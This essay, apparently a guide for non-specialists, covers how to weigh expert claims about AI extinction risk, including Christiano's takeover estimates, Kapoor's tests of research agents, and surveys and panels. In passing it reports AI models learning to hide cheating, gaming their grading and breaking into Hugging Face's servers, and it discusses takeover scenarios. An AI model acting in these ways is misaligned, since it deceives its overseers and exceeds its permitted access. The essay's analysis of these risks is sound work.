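Eighteen people are too few to represent any larger group, and METR calls some of the averages fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Most of the experts had experience forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. But the pattern is plausible, and it helps to explain why early milestones haven't settled the argument about extinction.

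If we ignore disasters caused by weaker systems, the risk by a given year is roughly

P(catastrophe by year T) = P(superintelligence by year T) × P(catastrophe, if superintelligence exists)

Faster progress raises the first factor, the chance that superintelligence arrives by a given date. A sceptic might have put that chance at 5% by 2036 and 80% by 2100, with a 2% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Her estimate of the risk would then be 0.1% by 2036 and 1.6% by 2100. If the Riemann proof led her to raise her chances of superintelligence to 40% and 95%, her estimate of the risk by 2036 would rise eightfold to 0.8%, but her estimate by 2100 would rise only to 1.9%. Even if she became certain that superintelligence was coming by 2036, her estimate would be 2%, well below Hubinger's 10%. To reach 10% with a 40% chance of superintelligence, she would have to raise her chance of catastrophe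 if it arrives from 2% to 25%.

The forecasting errors are a strong reason to distrust anyone who is sure that superintelligence is many decades away, but they are not evidence that it would kill us. Fast progress could make that outcome more likely by leaving less time to solve alignment, but whether it does depends on how hard alignment is and how quickly safety research can speed up. We can't learn either from the mathematics results.

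The AI Impacts respondents apparently judged timelines and risk separately. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for when machines would outperform people at everything moved from 2060 to 2047, while the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell.

It is also unclear how much we can infer about superintelligence from AI's success in mathematics. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be right, but that AI's ability may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming. In that case, AI might solve the hardest problems in those subjects and still struggle to plan a wedding.

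### Knowing how AI systems fail

Researchers who forecast poorly can still be good judges of the systems they work on. A safety researcher might train a model to stop cheating on tests, find that it has only learned to hide the cheating, and try something else the next week. Like the anaesthetist, she gets quick, repeated feedback on similar systems. When she says that a method doesn't work on current models, she is making a kind of judgement she has practised, so outsiders should take it seriously even if her guess about 2040 is worthless.

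The probability of extinction also depends on what companies release, how governments react, whether anyone notices a problem in time and what people do next. A structural engineer can tell you that a girder is cracked, but to forecast how many bridges will collapse this century, she would also have to predict maintenance budgets, traffic and the weather.

Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate, which is true when the errors cancel out. Averaging helps less when everyone is surprised by the same thing, as the 2022 respondents were by ChatGPT. The 5% median is a useful guess, but readers shouldn't treat it like a measured accident rate.

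AI researchers have studied how existing models fail, but a superintelligence might fail in other ways or be easier to control than they fear.

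## How should an outsider weigh company researchers against independent commentators?

An outsider should ask how much each speaker knows about the particular claim, and working for an AI company is a poor measure of that. Geoffrey Hinton has not worked for one since 2023, yet he helped develop the methods that all AI companies use. Some of the best evidence on whether AI can do its own research comes from a team led by academics at Princeton. Agreement is harder to weigh, because many of the speakers have learned from one another, and a long list of names may represent only a few separate judgements.

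### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts and can't judge the technical question herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

1. The arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other's arguments.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications.
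4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Arguments are of limited help to an outsider because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't check them. But she can see how well each expert handles objections in a debate. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. A quick, smooth answer is a much weaker sign, since people can be coached to give one. This caution applies to podcasts, where much of the public argument about AI takes place.

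To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research reports on cancer drugs. Only 5% of the reports funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those funded by non-profits. A discipline can also share a bias, for instance if its members exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. That could happen in AI safety research as easily as in an AI company.

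Goldman thinks track records may be the best of his five sources of evidence. Only specialists can predict an eclipse decades ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether they were right. AI researchers have a mixed track record on the speed of AI progress and none on extinction.

He also distinguishes between strong and weak experts. A strong expert knows many of the true answers to a field's main questions. A weak expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it, but may have drawn the wrong conclusions. Many people are weak experts on AI risk, but nobody can yet tell who the strong experts are on the probability that AI will kill everyone, or whether there are any.

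The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about novices. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she argues that ordinary citizens can reliably judge whether trustworthy scientists agree, and uses climate change as her example. Her criteria cover a person's expertise, honesty and willingness to respond to evidence. Someone who cherry-picks data, misrepresents opponents or keeps repeating refuted claims should lose the reader's trust.

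Climate change suits this method because nearly everyone who meets Anderson's criteria agrees that people are warming the planet, but people who seem to meet them disagree widely about AI. The criteria can therefore help a reader rule out some unreliable sources, but not choose between two reliable ones who disagree. They are also easy to misuse, because a reader who already thinks the warnings are hype will notice exaggeration on the worried side and forgive it in a sceptic.

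*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is even more pessimistic about whether this sort of exercise reliably leads from doubt to a better justified belief. That pessimism seems right for any exact probability of extinction, on which a reader may do best to stay undecided, but too strong for narrower claims, such as whether a particular company has a plan for aligning superintelligence.

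### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with the people who do it. Collins had spent years talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, but had done none of their research. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist each answered written questions about the subject, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

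A person who has never trained a model can still understand the debate about AI very well, but will probably be worse at noticing what published work leaves out, such as failed versions of an experiment.

Judging AI risk takes knowledge of at least two kinds of work, building AI systems and aligning them. Hinton has contributed a great deal to the first but published little on the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has never built a frontier model, but he developed many of the arguments that alignment researchers still discuss. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed newsletter about AI, has almost purely interactional expertise, meaning that he can discuss the research fluently but doesn't do it himself. Readers may learn more about the state of the argument from him than from a company researcher who works on one narrow problem, but he can't report from experience that a training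 method fails.

### Why "company" and "independent" are poor labels

The table sorts nine well-known speakers by their work. The last column is a judgement based on their public roles, since labs rarely announce who has tried an unreleased model.

| Speaker | Main positions | Technical work on AI | Work on alignment | Likely access to unreleased frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto | Pioneer of neural networks | Little | Little since he left Google in 2023 |
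| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal; founder of LawZero, a safety non-profit | Pioneer of neural networks | Yes, in recent years | Little |
| Yann LeCun | Professor, New York University; founder of a start-up | Pioneer of neural networks | Some proposals for safer designs | At Meta, until late 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center; OpenAI Foundation board | Helped invent a standard training method | His main work | Possibly, through his board role |
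| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of MIRI | Little | His main work, mostly theory | Little |
| Gary Marcus | Emeritus professor, New York University; writer | Cognitive science; founded a machine-learning start-up | Little | Little |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Princeton University; co-founders of STABL, a research non-profit | Testing AI systems | Little | Little |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Newsletter writer | None | None | Little |

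Christiano is hard to classify as either a company researcher or an independent commentator, because a journalist could accurately call him an OpenAI insider, a non-profit researcher or a government adviser. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and praised him as "an independent voice" on the industry's safeguards. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he must stay out of all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

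Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, is a similar case. When he joined the board, OpenAI introduced him as a professor and director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Someone comparing "academics" with "industry" would have to put him in both groups or leave him out.

Independent commentators can also have a stake in the debate. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, complains that predictions of AI catastrophe rely too much on science fiction, although he finds it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of confinement. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, discloses that he represents plaintiffs in eight copyright lawsuits over AI training. His argument may be good, but he has as clear an interest as many company employees.

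The labels don't predict people's opinions either. LeCun spent about twelve years at Meta and is one of the best-known sceptics, while Yudkowsky, who has never worked at a frontier lab, expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Marcus doubts that language models will ever lead to human-level AI, yet in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful ones.

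LeCun's three main arguments are that language models understand too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, and that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. AI's recent mathematical results make the first argument look weaker, though proving a theorem requires little knowledge of the physical world. Those results don't bear on the second argument. The third depends on people surviving the early failures and learning from them. Yudkowsky denies that they will, because he thinks a superintelligence that escapes control will not allow a second attempt. Knowing who employs each man does not help an outsider decide between them on that point.

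### Five questions to ask

Goldman's list can be turned into a short procedure for any public statement about AI risk:

1. Which claim is the speaker making, about what outcome and over what period?
2. What does the speaker know that bears on that claim?
3. What evidence does the speaker offer, and can anyone else check it?
4. What does the speaker stand to gain or lose?
5. Who is the best-informed person who disagrees, and what exactly do they dispute?

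The first step is to identify the claim, because the other answers depend on it. Hinton's Nobel Prize is a good reason to listen to him on how neural networks learn, but a much weaker reason to listen to him on whether China would honour a treaty.

### Christiano on AI takeover

In November 2026, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition also covers a takeover that everyone survives. He was therefore making a version of claim 2 (that the risk is at least some stated figure) about loss of control rather than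 extinction.

His figures depend on the period and on what companies do. If they develop AI as fast as possible, he considers a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip". In an interview the following week (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers move at full speed without precautions. These estimates are fairly consistent, since a steady risk of 21% a year would add up to about 50% over three years (1 − 0.79³), and he expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

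The headlines were less precise. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano telling his audience that this was true for most people in the room. Wells summarised the lecture as "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim, because the most likely cause of death can have a probability well below 50%. Cancer, for example, is the leading cause of death in Canada but accounts for only about a quarter of deaths there. If someone had a 21% chance of dying in an AI accident, and the usual causes split the other 79% in their current proportions, cancer would get about 20% and AI would be the most likely cause.

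Few people know more than Christiano about whether anyone can align a superintelligence. According to Patel's summary of the interview, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control one. This is strong evidence for claim 3, that nobody has an adequate method. His background is less relevant to how soon superintelligence will arrive, and even less relevant to how governments would react.

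Some of his evidence can be checked. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. He also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both companies' systems. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he said in Toronto that he expects AI to go wrong because training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading. Researchers can observe this gaming in current models, but the argument from there to models that overthrow governments is still about systems nobody has built.

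His interests could bias him in either direction. He sits on the board of a foundation that holds a large stake in OpenAI, but when he joined he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His own non-profit works on the problem he warns about, so he has a professional reason to think it important.

Christiano also recommends a pause, which comes under claim 5. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, he argues, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that would not. He admitted to Patel that this view is not widely held. The admission counts in his favour on Anderson's criterion of honesty, but it also means that his recommendation is not evidence that the field wants a pause.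 He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, so headlines that call him an OpenAI board member are not evidence of what the rest of the board thinks.

Splitting his estimate in two helps identify the best-informed opponent. He gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" that somebody will have superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a takeover risk of more than 10% in that year implies a chance of more than 30% that a takeover quickly follows superintelligence (0.10 ÷ 0.33). A critic can dispute either number. For example, someone who accepted the 30% but gave superintelligence only a 2% chance of arriving within the year would put the year's takeover risk at 0.6%.

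At the same event, Hinton warned that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control. He is well placed to judge how far neural networks have come. On control, he is mostly describing a field in which others do the research, so Christiano is the better source.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on what slows AI down

In the same week, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a rival position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. AI may find new drugs much faster, for instance, but each one will still need years of clinical trials. They want many kinds of defence against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one, and they call society's resilience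 the most neglected.

This contradicts Christiano less than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues do not say that extinction is impossible or that anyone has solved alignment, and they give no probability of catastrophe. A reader could accept everything in the previous paragraph along with claims 1, 3 and 4. Kapoor and colleagues differ with Christiano mainly over how soon superintelligence might arrive, how much it could do, and how to respond. They agree that slowing AI progress can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe.

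Kapoor and Narayanan are computer scientists who study how well AI systems work outside the demonstrations that companies choose. This work makes them good judges of what AI can do now and how organisations adopt it, but they learn less from it about what a system far more capable than any person would do. Their case, first set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), rests partly on comparing AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control.

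Narayanan and Kapoor also have something to lose if they decide that Christiano was right. STABL, the non-profit they are starting with Bommasani, has a research agenda built on their view of AI as normal technology, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they announced a book about that view for 2027.

I think the best objection from Christiano's side is that the bottlenecks Kapoor and his colleagues describe mostly slow down people who want to use AI. A hospital has to train its staff and wait for regulators, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not have to wait for anyone to adopt them. Kapoor and his colleagues could answer that this is why they want more resilience, since better-defended servers would have kept the agents out. Whether that answer works depends on how much more capable the attackers become. Their position is convincing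 on jobs and medicine, but less so on takeover.

Other academics reject the whole framing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace talk of superintelligence back to 1990s science fiction and call it a "scandal" that the idea still shapes debate. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies and has been a marketing term since 1956. She may well be right about the history, but an agent can break into a company's servers regardless of what it is called. An outsider looking for the strongest reply to Christiano will therefore get more from critics who dispute his estimates than from those who object to his terms.

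### Testing the claim instead of the expert

Kapoor has also collected evidence, which is more useful than arguing about whom to trust. Christiano's short timeline relies on a rapid intelligence explosion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI research AI agents could do on their own in the summer of 2026.

Most earlier tests gave agents a score to improve, such as how fast a program runs, and a computer could check the result. In real research, somebody has to decide which ideas to try and what would count as an answer. Other teams had sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but reviewers are overworked and inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention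 only the one that was accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues designed "shadow evaluations" to avoid these problems. They took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, and gave an AI agent the main research question from each. One was about controlling a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other about detecting when a certain type of neural network is likely to fail. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further computing power and full access to the web. It could not look up the answer, because nobody had published it. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then graded its paper as conference reviewers would.

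They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours and never really started again. In the second project, the agent ruled out six approaches in fourteen hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent, even though their own automated reviewers never recommended acceptance.

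These results are only weak evidence against a very short timeline. There were only two papers, and the graders, who knew that AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, some researchers thought the software around the model needed tighter constraints, which could have fixed some of the failures. When the team repeated one project with an OpenAI model in OpenAI's own software, the model failed in much the same ways, though this time it spent all its credit in just over two days.

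A separate group got a similar result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it had not seen. The AI's best attempts achieved at most 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' technique.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found evidence pointing the other way. METR randomly assigned people to work with either a newer or an older Claude model and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is compatible with the shadow evaluations because the METR task had a clear score and people were in charge. AI could speed up research a great deal in this way long before it could run a project alone. Kirgis and colleagues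 allow that much faster AI progress may not require AI to do open-ended research, so Christiano could accept all their results and still be worried.

An outsider needs to trust Kapoor much less to use this study than to adopt his opinion, because the team published the graders' full reviews and the logs for the paper that has since become public. The team also plans to repeat the test on stronger models. If the same kind of grader starts accepting agents' work, Christiano's timeline will look more plausible, whatever anyone thinks of the team.

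### Why many voices may count as few

Two days after Coxon resigned, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that several well-known figures had backed him. How much their support should persuade a reader depends on how they came to agree.

Goldman works this out with likelihood ratios. In the earlier example, a researcher's belief in a serious danger has a ratio of 1.5, which raises a reader's estimate from 10% to about 14%. If a second, equally reliable researcher reached the same view separately, the combined ratio is 2.25 and the estimate rises to 20%. But if the second researcher would repeat the first one's view 80% of the time whether it was right or wrong, his ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1. The estimate then stays at 14%, no matter how many researchers like him agree.

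Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Statisticians measure how far people's errors go together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If n equally reliable people give estimates whose errors each have variance σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent people it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

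effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.2, 100 opinions are worth 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8.

| Average correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However many people join a group, its effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten people from separate circles, with a correlation of 0.05, would count for more than 1,000 colleagues with a correlation of 0.2. Nobody has measured ρ for AI researchers, so these figures only illustrate how quickly extra opinions stop helping. Agreement doesn't raise ρ when people agree because they are right, as astronomers do about the next eclipse.

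The people giving the warnings have many reasons to make the same errors. Chivers notes that Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016. Both later worked at OpenAI. Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, so researchers at the two rival companies inherited many of the same ideas. Hinton organises the lectures at which Christiano spoke. If these people share a wrong assumption, for example about how easily programming skill turns into power over people, many of them will make the same mistake.

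Sceptics also influence one another. Kapoor was Narayanan's doctoral student, and the two have written so much together that their agreement should count for little more than one opinion. Critics at universities read and cite each other and work under similar incentives. They may also underestimate AI for the same reason, such as that few of them can try the strongest models. A journalist who quotes three of them for balance may therefore be repeating a single argument.

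According to Goldman, someone who hears another person's argument, looks hard for flaws and ends up agreeing still adds evidence, because she might have found a flaw. On this basis, Hinton and Bengio count for more than two people who feared AI from the start. Both spent decades building neural networks and became publicly alarmed only around 2023, when the systems improved faster than they had expected. They may have influenced each other, though, so their views are probably worth less than two fully separate opinions.

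The same test favours the shadow evaluations, because many of the co-authors did not share the core team's doubts about self-improving AI. They put their names to the finding that the agents failed, though they still disagree about why.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun understand the technology about equally well, but they disagree about whether it could end humanity. LeCun worked in Hinton's research group in the 1980s and later alongside Bengio at Bell Labs, and the three shared a Turing Award for closely related work. Their disagreement probably has little to do with how neural networks work, so an outsider should look for its source in their assumptions about what goals AI systems will have and how much time people will have to correct mistakes.

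## How can you find out what a field thinks now?

No single source gives an up-to-date and representative picture of what AI researchers think. News stories can appear within hours, but they mostly quote people who are already well known. Surveys also include lesser-known researchers, but the answers can be two years old by the time they are published. Official assessments weigh the evidence carefully but don't count how many experts hold each view. An outsider has to combine all of these and check what each one measured.

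### Whom journalists quote

The most detailed count of which AI researchers appear in the news dates from 2019. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. Ten people received 77% of the mentions in the UK group, and another ten received 70% in the US group. More than half of the academics in each group had no mentions.

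The team found no relationship between how often other researchers cited someone and how often the news mentioned them. Ties to industry mattered far more. The 16% of academics who had them received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the citations. Companies' large publicity departments may explain part of this, but companies also hire people who are already famous. One appearance also leads to more, because journalists short of time tend to go back to anyone who speaks well, and some admitted to reusing quotes from other outlets.

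The study covers AI in general and ends three years before ChatGPT, so its percentages may not hold for today's argument about extinction. But the same few names do keep coming up. When Axios explained p(doom) in September 2026, it gave the views of Roman Yampolskiy, Yann LeCun, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton. Three of the five run or founded AI companies, and nobody chose any of them to represent the field.

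Journalists can even use the word "expert" in a way that favours the companies. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The newspaper tended to call company people "AI experts", but it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

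Extreme views also attract more readers. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* mentions a Guardian journalist who wrote in 2023 that his piece on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as the one on its best cases. That is only one pair of articles, but an editor who sees such numbers has a reason to commission more warnings.

Journalists' preference for quoting extreme views can greatly distort how a field looks to readers. Imagine that of 1,000 researchers, 800 hold moderate views, 100 are very worried and 100 are dismissive. If journalists are ten times as likely to quote someone at either extreme, those 200 researchers will supply 71% of the quotes (2,000 out of every 2,800). Readers would conclude that the field is split into two camps, even though most researchers hold moderate views.

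News coverage can also be biased towards enthusiasm, as the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* argues. Earlier research by the institute found that 33% of the sources in UK coverage of AI came from industry and 17% from universities, and companies mostly want to talk about their products.

Some outlets run small polls. For *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, The Conversation asked five experts that question, and three said no. Even if the five had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with anything from 15% to 95% of the field saying no. The editors presumably picked people they knew would write a clear answer, so the true uncertainty is larger. The five answers are worth reading for their arguments, but the three-to-two split is almost no evidence of how opinion divides across the field.

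### Assessments by expert panels

The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the most careful attempt to establish what experts can jointly say about AI's risks. It grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 30, write it and send early drafts to specialists in each subject. Senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then comment on a full draft. All these reviewers advise, but the writers decide what goes in, and Bengio takes final responsibility.

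The contributors disagree about a great deal. Sayash Kapoor, who expects slow-moving institutions to limit AI's effects, is in the writing group. The senior advisers include Hinton, who thinks we don't know how to control a superintelligence, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey because he found its questions alarmist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed the draft. A statement that gets past all these readers is unlikely to be eccentric. But the contributors don't vote on the text, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it.

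The 2026 edition defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It says expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly". Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring the systems will notice dangerous behaviour in time. Experts also disagree about exactly which abilities an AI would need, but the candidates include hiding its actions, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems were not capable enough to cause loss of control.

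This way of recording disagreement is honest but imprecise, since "some experts" could mean 5% of the field or 60%. The report is therefore no help with claim 2, that the probability of extinction is at least some stated figure. It is much better evidence for claim 3, that nobody has an adequate method for aligning superintelligence, because it calls alignment "an open scientific problem" and records no dissent on that point.

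In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a newer panel with a wider mandate, to document both consensus and disagreement about AI. It has 40 members, who are scientists and other experts, and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, warns that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking", which again comes close to claim 3. The members affirm a "broad consensus" on the findings, but none of them has to endorse every point.

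Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that a "smoothed" consensus of this kind hides disagreements the panel should show. Forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and a reader can't tell where they did or how they settled it. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe reflects the research interests of some prominent members. They also ask whether governments can filter the text, as they do when they approve summaries by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. The panel's disclaimer partly answers this question by stating that the members had full discretion over the content.

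Their complaint about hidden disagreement seems reasonable, and the panel could fix the problem fairly easily. IPCC authors use "likely" only for a probability of at least 66%, and attach a level of confidence to their main findings. The UN panel could do the same, or publish the number of members who accept each statement. Forty people are too few to represent a field, but readers would still learn far more from "31 of 40" than from "broad consensus".

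The two assessments also share contributors, so they are not fully independent judgements. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the first and sit on the second.

Panels can work quickly when they stick to one subject. On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the UN panel published a short study of the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel concludes that greater ability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they do. It also points out that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. But the study gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, so it does not address claim 2.

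### Counting papers

Another method, used in climate science, is to count the positions taken in published papers. In 2004 Naomi Oreskes reported on the abstracts of 928 papers on global climate change published in scientific journals between 1993 and 2003. Three quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted the consensus that human activity was warming the planet. None rejected it, and the rest dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position.

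John Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2013, with 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Volunteers rated each one without seeing who had written it. About 66% took no position on whether people cause global warming, 32.6% endorsed the idea, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% expressed uncertainty. The famous 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. To check the ratings, the team asked the papers' authors to rate their own work and got almost the same figure.

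Counting papers works for climate change because the papers report measurements of something already happening. No superintelligence exists to measure, so a count of AI papers would collect opinions and arguments about the future, and publishing these in a journal doesn't make them better evidence.

Papers that take no position are also a bigger problem in AI than in climate science. A climate scientist who takes the human cause of warming for granted may not bother to mention it, so leaving out papers that don't mention it does little harm. But an engineer who publishes a faster way to train image models may think extinction from AI is likely, absurd or outside her field. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 AI papers never mention extinction, 90 treat it as a serious risk and 10 dismiss it. Cook's method would give a consensus of 90%, based on 1% of the papers.

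The papers that do take a position would also be a biased sample. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that critics of these arguments mostly write in blogs, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that their objections get much less attention in academic work. People who think a danger is imaginary seldom write papers about it, so counting papers would miss most of them and make the field look more worried than it is.

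Paper counts could still help with claim 3. A team could collect every paper that tests an alignment method and record how often the method keeps working on more capable models. This would measure results instead of opinions, and it would go out of date more slowly than most surveys if the team added new papers each month.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether opinion is changing. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and plans to send panel members new questions every month until 2028. The expert members are 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Computer scientists make up less than a quarter of the experts, so "the median LEAP expert" is not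 the same as the median AI researcher.

The first three rounds, which the institute published in November 2025, were mainly about how fast AI would improve and spread. The median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or the car did in the last century. Experts expected more progress than the public did on 71% of the forecasts the institute compared.

LEAP's questions have a great advantage over most questions about doom because their answers eventually become known. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. AI helped to solve two such problems within about a year. One result can't show which group will be right about everything else, but after several dozen results the institute should be able to say whose forecasts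 deserve more weight.

The published rounds did not ask for a probability of extinction, so they are no evidence for claim 2. Asking the panel the same risk question every six months would help the institute track what experts think now. The answers would show whether events such as the break-in at Hugging Face had changed anyone's mind, which no survey from 2023 can show.

### When a vote share became a probability

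LEAP also shows how easily a summary can change the meaning of a survey result. In one question, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. It then reported these predicted percentages as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

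In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) pointed out that these were forecasts of a vote, not probabilities. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate would still answer 23% if she expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

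Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, had already defended calling the figures probabilities when replying to Bouchard's earlier criticism of the question's framing. There is no objective way to decide which scenario has come true, so the institute uses the panel's later judgement instead, which also lets it reward accurate forecasts. Murphy conceded only that the summary should have made clear that each scenario was the best match of the three. By 2 December, after Bouchard raised the point about votes, the institute had changed its report to describe the 23% as an expected share of the panel's votes.

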